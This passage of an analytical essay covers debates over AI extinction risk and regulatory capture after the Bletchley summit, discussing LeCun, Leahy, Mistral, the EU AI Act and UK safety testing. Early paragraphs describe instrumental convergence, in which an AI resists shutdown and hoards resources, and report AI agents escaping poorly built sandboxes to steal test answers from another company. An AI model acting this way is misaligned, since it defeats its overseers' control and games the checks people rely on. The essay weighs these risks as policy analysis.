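The case for worry also rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly any purpose. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible will make more if it has more metal and electricity, and if nobody switches it off. It may therefore gather resources and resist shutdown without seeking power for its own sake. Einstein is a poor counterexample because he lived among equals and didn't need to outmanoeuvre them to do physics. Häggström concedes that this argument lacks the certainty of a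 mathematical theorem, and a trained model may not pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

The Hugging Face attack fits this account better than it fits LeCun's. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes. If so, an ordinary instruction to pass a test led agents with no desire to dominate to break into another company. LeCun may still be right that good engineering would have prevented the attack, and stealing test answers is a long way from ending humanity. It remains disputed whether engineers can keep building secure sandboxes as agents get better at escaping them.

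LeCun's other reassurances vary in strength. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but anyone can cheaply undo that training in models with open weights, which he has championed. He also argued that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. That is plausible as long as the speed of progress depends on human researchers, but Häggström worries that progress could become much faster once AI does AI research as well as people do. LeCun's comparison of AI to jets has also changed. He earlier used it to argue that regulating AI was premature, as regulating jets would have been in 1925, but he now says that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

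Mensch has moved a little in the same direction. According to Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, he told CNBC in September 2026 that the American safety debate had been a cover for competitors' "negligence". But he also said that agents with many tools can do things "that you do not expect" and that companies need systems to contain them. This is loss of control on a small scale, which is almost exactly what the participants in roundtable 3 had warned of.

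### What roundtable 3 concluded

Roundtable 3 went further than the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions catastrophic harm but not extinction. The roundtable's participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI if it was misused or not properly aligned or controlled.

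If nobody can rule out a very large harm, governments have a reason to find out more before the technology arrives, whatever they later decide to do. This answers LeCun's charge that the debate was premature. It justifies spending some official time on the subject, but doesn't establish how much.

The participants also thought that stronger action might be suitable in the near term, including tighter restrictions or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier AI development. People could enjoy the benefits of existing systems while researchers worked on safety. This was much narrower than Leahy's moratorium, and any such measure would depend on governments being able to stop "bad actors" from getting round it. The government published the summary as a record of the discussion, not as its own policy.

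### A halt and the people who would ignore it

That condition is the main difficulty with Leahy's proposal, because a halt puts whoever obeys it at a disadvantage to whoever does not. Gomez had made the point in June 2023 about a much milder idea, a six-month pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which he called "not plausibly implementable".

In September 2026, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Constantin reported that Mistral had no plans to slow down, and Mensch expected its next model to narrow the American lead "very significantly". A voluntary slowdown by the leading companies would have helped Mistral narrow it. A law could bind companies that refuse to slow down voluntarily, but a national law mostly doesn't apply to companies abroad.

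Leahy answers that the ban should be global. He now speaks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and compares it to nuclear weapons. In the interview with Ashby he called it an "adversary" rather than a weapon or a tool, and said it would destroy any nation that built it, including the first. If governments believed this, each would have a selfish reason to stop and would need much less policing. But a government that found LeCun more convincing would think a rival that stopped had dropped out of a race. The nuclear comparison isn't wholly encouraging either, since nine countries have nuclear weapons despite decades of treaties and inspections.

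Inspectors could look for the large amounts of computing power needed to train a frontier model. Stability AI suggested to the US Senate that cloud companies report very large training runs, which would help inspectors find them. Open weights are harder to deal with, since a moratorium could stop new releases but not recall models people already have.

Legislators have nevertheless taken up the idea. By September 2026 there were bills in both the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who used to work at Conjecture and now runs ControlAI, argued that governments should act instead of waiting for another warning shot. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make the ban permanent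 and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News) likens to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Another objection to the bill concerns how it defines superintelligence. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the ban would cover systems people use today, judging by how the bill's own sponsors describe those systems. Legislators could avoid this by defining superintelligence as something well beyond today's systems, but inspectors would then need a way to recognise it before anyone had finished building it.

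## Who was accused of regulatory capture, and how far the charge holds

Most of the rules under discussion in 2023 would have cost some companies far more than others, unlike a ban on superintelligence, which would bind every company alike. Several guests at Bletchley suspected that the leading AI companies were shaping the rules to benefit themselves, which they called regulatory capture, but they disagreed about what the companies wanted.

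### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it, though he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An industry that wins a cash subsidy has to share it with every new firm the money attracts, so Stigler expected industries with enough political power to seek control over entry instead. He also found companies using rules against rival industries. In the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to lorries, Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the train, but allowed it 14,000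 if it served only one.

Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think this method finds capture too easily, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They define capture as a repeated shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest is, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry deliberately caused much of the move. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing the rule, from weak capture, where the rule still does more good than harm.

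### Opposite accusations

LeCun told the Financial Times before the summit that the leading labs "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". On 29 October 2023, in a post on X that DailyAI reproduced, he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "massive corporate lobbying". He warned that if governments regulated open-source AI out of existence, a few companies in China and on the US West Coast would control what people see and read. He said that warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two scientists who shared his Turing Award, gave the lobbyists ammunition, but he did not accuse either of them of lobbying.

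Leahy thought the labs wanted too little regulation. He accused them of capturing the summit to avoid binding rules, and thought they were using responsible capability scaling to do it. Under such a policy, a company sets the limits for its own models, judges whether a model has exceeded them, and can change them if it has. A government that accepts this arrangement has less reason to pass a law.

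Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, told Perrigo at the summit that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She feared that if companies set the tone, regulation would entrench them further. Her charge resembled LeCun's, but she wanted governments to regulate. She also differed from Leahy, whose remedy was a moratorium. She was glad that the organisers had made more room for near-term harms.

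LeCun and Leahy could both have been right, each about a different kind of rule. A company may welcome a licence its rivals can't afford and still resist an inspector who could stop its next model.

### Rules that favour large companies

Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If, hypothetically, a law required every AI developer to spend £5 million a year on testing, lawyers and paperwork, a start-up with revenue of £20 million would spend a quarter of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of £20 billion would spend 0.025%. The start-up might have to close, which could make the law worth its cost to the large company.

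Regulation in other industries has burdened small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established companies bear the costs of American drug approval far more easily than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. Either set of rules may still be good for the public on balance, so an unequal burden doesn't prove capture.

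Legislators can spare small companies by setting a compute threshold, which limits a rule to models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train. Suppose the invented law applies only above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the start-up's largest model took 10^23, a hundredth of the threshold. The start-up then pays nothing. It loses this protection if it tries to catch up with the leaders, but by then it might be spending £200 million on a single training run, and the £5 million would add 2.5% to that.

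A threshold would not protect an open developer that had grown past it from a law requiring companies to be able to withdraw dangerous models. A company could not comply after publishing a model's weights, however much money it had. LeCun's worry is strongest here, because such a law would end open releases at the frontier even if its supporters cared only about safety.

### Fear and self-interest

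LeCun had much less evidence about what the labs intended. In the interview and the post, he pointed to their lobbying and who would gain from it, which is how Stigler reasoned. Altman had asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most capable models, but he said at the same hearing that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects. The remark may have been tactical, but it fits poorly with a plan to shut them out.

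Sincere fear and commercial interest can also coincide. If Amodei believes that advanced AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is unusually careful, as he may, a strict testing law would appeal to him both as a worried scientist and as the head of a company that expects to pass. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which raises concerns about a central AI regulator, accepts that capture need not involve corruption. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the summit, argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that even challengers were asking governments to intervene. Stability AI was one of these challengers, as its proposals to the US Senate show.

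LeCun worked for Meta, which stood to gain if governments left open models alone. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's interests should therefore discount LeCun's accusation too, but it is better to judge both by the evidence.

LeCun has since repeated the charge. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used AI to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human involvement, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Britain's cyber agency observed a rise in AI-assisted attacks a year later, which makes the fear look better founded than he suggested.

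The three executives LeCun named no longer want quite the same thing, and may never have. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists their companies' proposals from July 2026. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release, at first voluntarily. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. But OpenAI and Google also signed a letter supporting open weights, organised by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the big labs already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. LeCun was right that rules could favour the big labs in this way, but he has not shown that the labs wanted them for that reason. Britain and the EU still let companies publish model weights.

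### What the voluntary promises produced

Leahy's charge fits the outcome of the summit better. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and the companies wrote their own safety policies. The testing statement of 2 November, as published by the UK government, expresses a "shared ambition" to work together. It gives governments a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models, but it does not require any company to hand over a model or penalise one for refusing. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the statement went beyond the early access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised in June.

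Officials had already learned how little that earlier promise specified. TIME reported in January 2025 that the government had asked the labs for their model weights and the labs had refused. The government dropped the request once it realised that it could run its tests through a chat interface. The labs agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. The testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to give detailed help with harmless viruses could do the same with dangerous ones.

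There is no public evidence that Meta or Mistral, the two open developers in the statement, ever let the institute test a model before release. The models that TIME identified as having been tested this way came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, lists access agreements with those three companies and Microsoft. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether Meta, among others, had given access to its latest model. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the subject (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Given that secrecy, the institute may have tested a Meta or Mistral model without anyone announcing it.

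AISI has often tested open-weight models after their release, when it is too late to withdraw a dangerous one. Earlier tests can be useful. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before launch.

The companies that cooperated have not always continued to do so. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute access first. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, though it had given similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before. Britain was still relying on voluntary cooperation that summer, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing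 Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported.

At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to explain, in a framework published by the Paris summit of February 2025, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so. Stability AI, Hugging Face, Aleph Alpha and Conjecture did not sign.

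Meta and Cohere published their frameworks in time, but Mistral missed the deadline and faced no penalty. Meta has since produced a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes how Meta applied it before launching its 2026 model. That is more than Meta disclosed in 2023. But Meta still wrote the thresholds, ran the evaluation and made the launch decision itself, which is what Leahy objected to.

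None of this shows that the labs caused the weak outcome. Sunak had said in the week before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate, and a two-day conference of 28 countries could not have passed a law. Leahy seems to have accepted this once he was there. He told Perrigo that Britain had done "something really phenomenal" and that a summit was for groundwork, not policymaking.

Some of that groundwork has since become law. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, asks developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework. A California law passed the same year requires large developers to publish one. If the labs backed responsible scaling to prevent legislation, it worked only temporarily.

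### Mistral and Aleph Alpha in Brussels

Smaller companies also lobbied, with some success. In autumn 2023, as the EU was finishing its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models. Mistral lobbied against them in Paris, and Aleph Alpha did so in Berlin. That November, the French, German and Italian governments jointly opposed such duties and proposed codes of conduct instead.

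Mistral's best-known lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had helped found the company. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), two experts independently cited him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. They said he had lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral from the EU AI Act's requirements.

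Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which helps explain how a company with one small model could have so much influence. When the American government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also had the advantage of being national champions in the EU's two largest economies.

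The deal that negotiators reached on 9 December 2023 gave the two companies part of what they wanted. The Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models instead of letting them regulate themselves. However, developers who publish their weights under a free and open licence do not have to write the technical documentation that others must give regulators and business customers. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

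Mistral 7B was far below that threshold. Aleph Alpha gained nothing from the open-source exemption while it kept its weights private, but it avoided the heaviest duties because its models were also below the threshold.

In their defence, the firms said that governments should regulate uses, not models, and that heavy duties would strengthen the American companies they were trying to catch. The second argument, which LeCun also made, was somewhat persuasive coming from Mistral, then six months old. It became less persuasive in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and members of the European Parliament complained that they had been defending European independence for an American company's benefit.

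By Carpenter and Moss's test, the firms' intent is clear, and the law did move in their direction, although other governments and companies pushed the same way. Harm to the public is much harder to show. The exemption for small open models probably reduced safety only slightly in 2023, when those models could do little harm. If open models below the threshold become dangerous as training gets more efficient, the exemption will look worse.

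### What the experts feared

Wei and colleagues studied how companies try to influence AI policy in the United States. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Britain and the EU. The interviews were anonymous, and the researchers did not approach anyone at a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then sorted the answers independently.

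Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none at all, which is closer to Leahy's charge than to LeCun's. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One said companies were not yet trying to do this because they still had to make their products profitable, and another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured so far.

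The people Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence. It came up in 15 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and 10 for influence through academia. Some interviewees worried, much as Leahy did, that Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments would shape later regulation. They also cited companies that asked governments to regulate particular uses instead of general-purpose models, which was Mensch's position, and companies that opposed rules for open-source models by arguing that open source drives economic growth. By this account, open-model advocates were setting the agenda too. Wei and colleagues list LeCun and Delangue among the people whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

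Seventeen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and the experts were giving opinions on negotiations they mostly saw from outside. They also spoke before any of the three jurisdictions was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Still, they came from varied backgrounds, and the researchers found that many companies supported regulation much less in private than in public. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's account of labs pressing for strict rules.

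### What became of the firms

Computing costs explain more of what happened to small developers after the summit than regulation does. Mostaque resigned from Stability AI in March 2024, saying that he wanted to work on decentralised AI. Forbes reported that month that the company had expected to spend about $99 million on computing in 2023, against revenue of about $11 million. Britain had no AI law at the time, and the EU's did not come into force until August.

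Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding within days of the Bletchley summit, though part of it was for research grants and future orders. By September 2024 it had stopped trying to compete on large language models, and Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European one was no longer enough for a business. The EU's duties for such models took effect only in August 2025. On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere signed an agreement to merge. An obvious reason for two companies of their size to merge is to share the cost of computers and researchers. Rules may also have mattered, since customers who want to keep their data out of American hands are a large part of the market for both.

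Mistral has done best of the smaller developers, and the AI Act did not deter its investors. It announced a €385 million round within days of the December 2023 deal on the Act. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and it had another funding round in September 2026. It now markets itself partly on European independence, so politics may have helped it more than regulation has hurt it.

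Meta could afford both the computers and the lawyers, but it stopped publishing the weights of its best model even though no law required it to. According to *Life After Llama*, the change followed a reorganisation of Meta's AI laboratories and a $14.3 billion outlay in June 2025.
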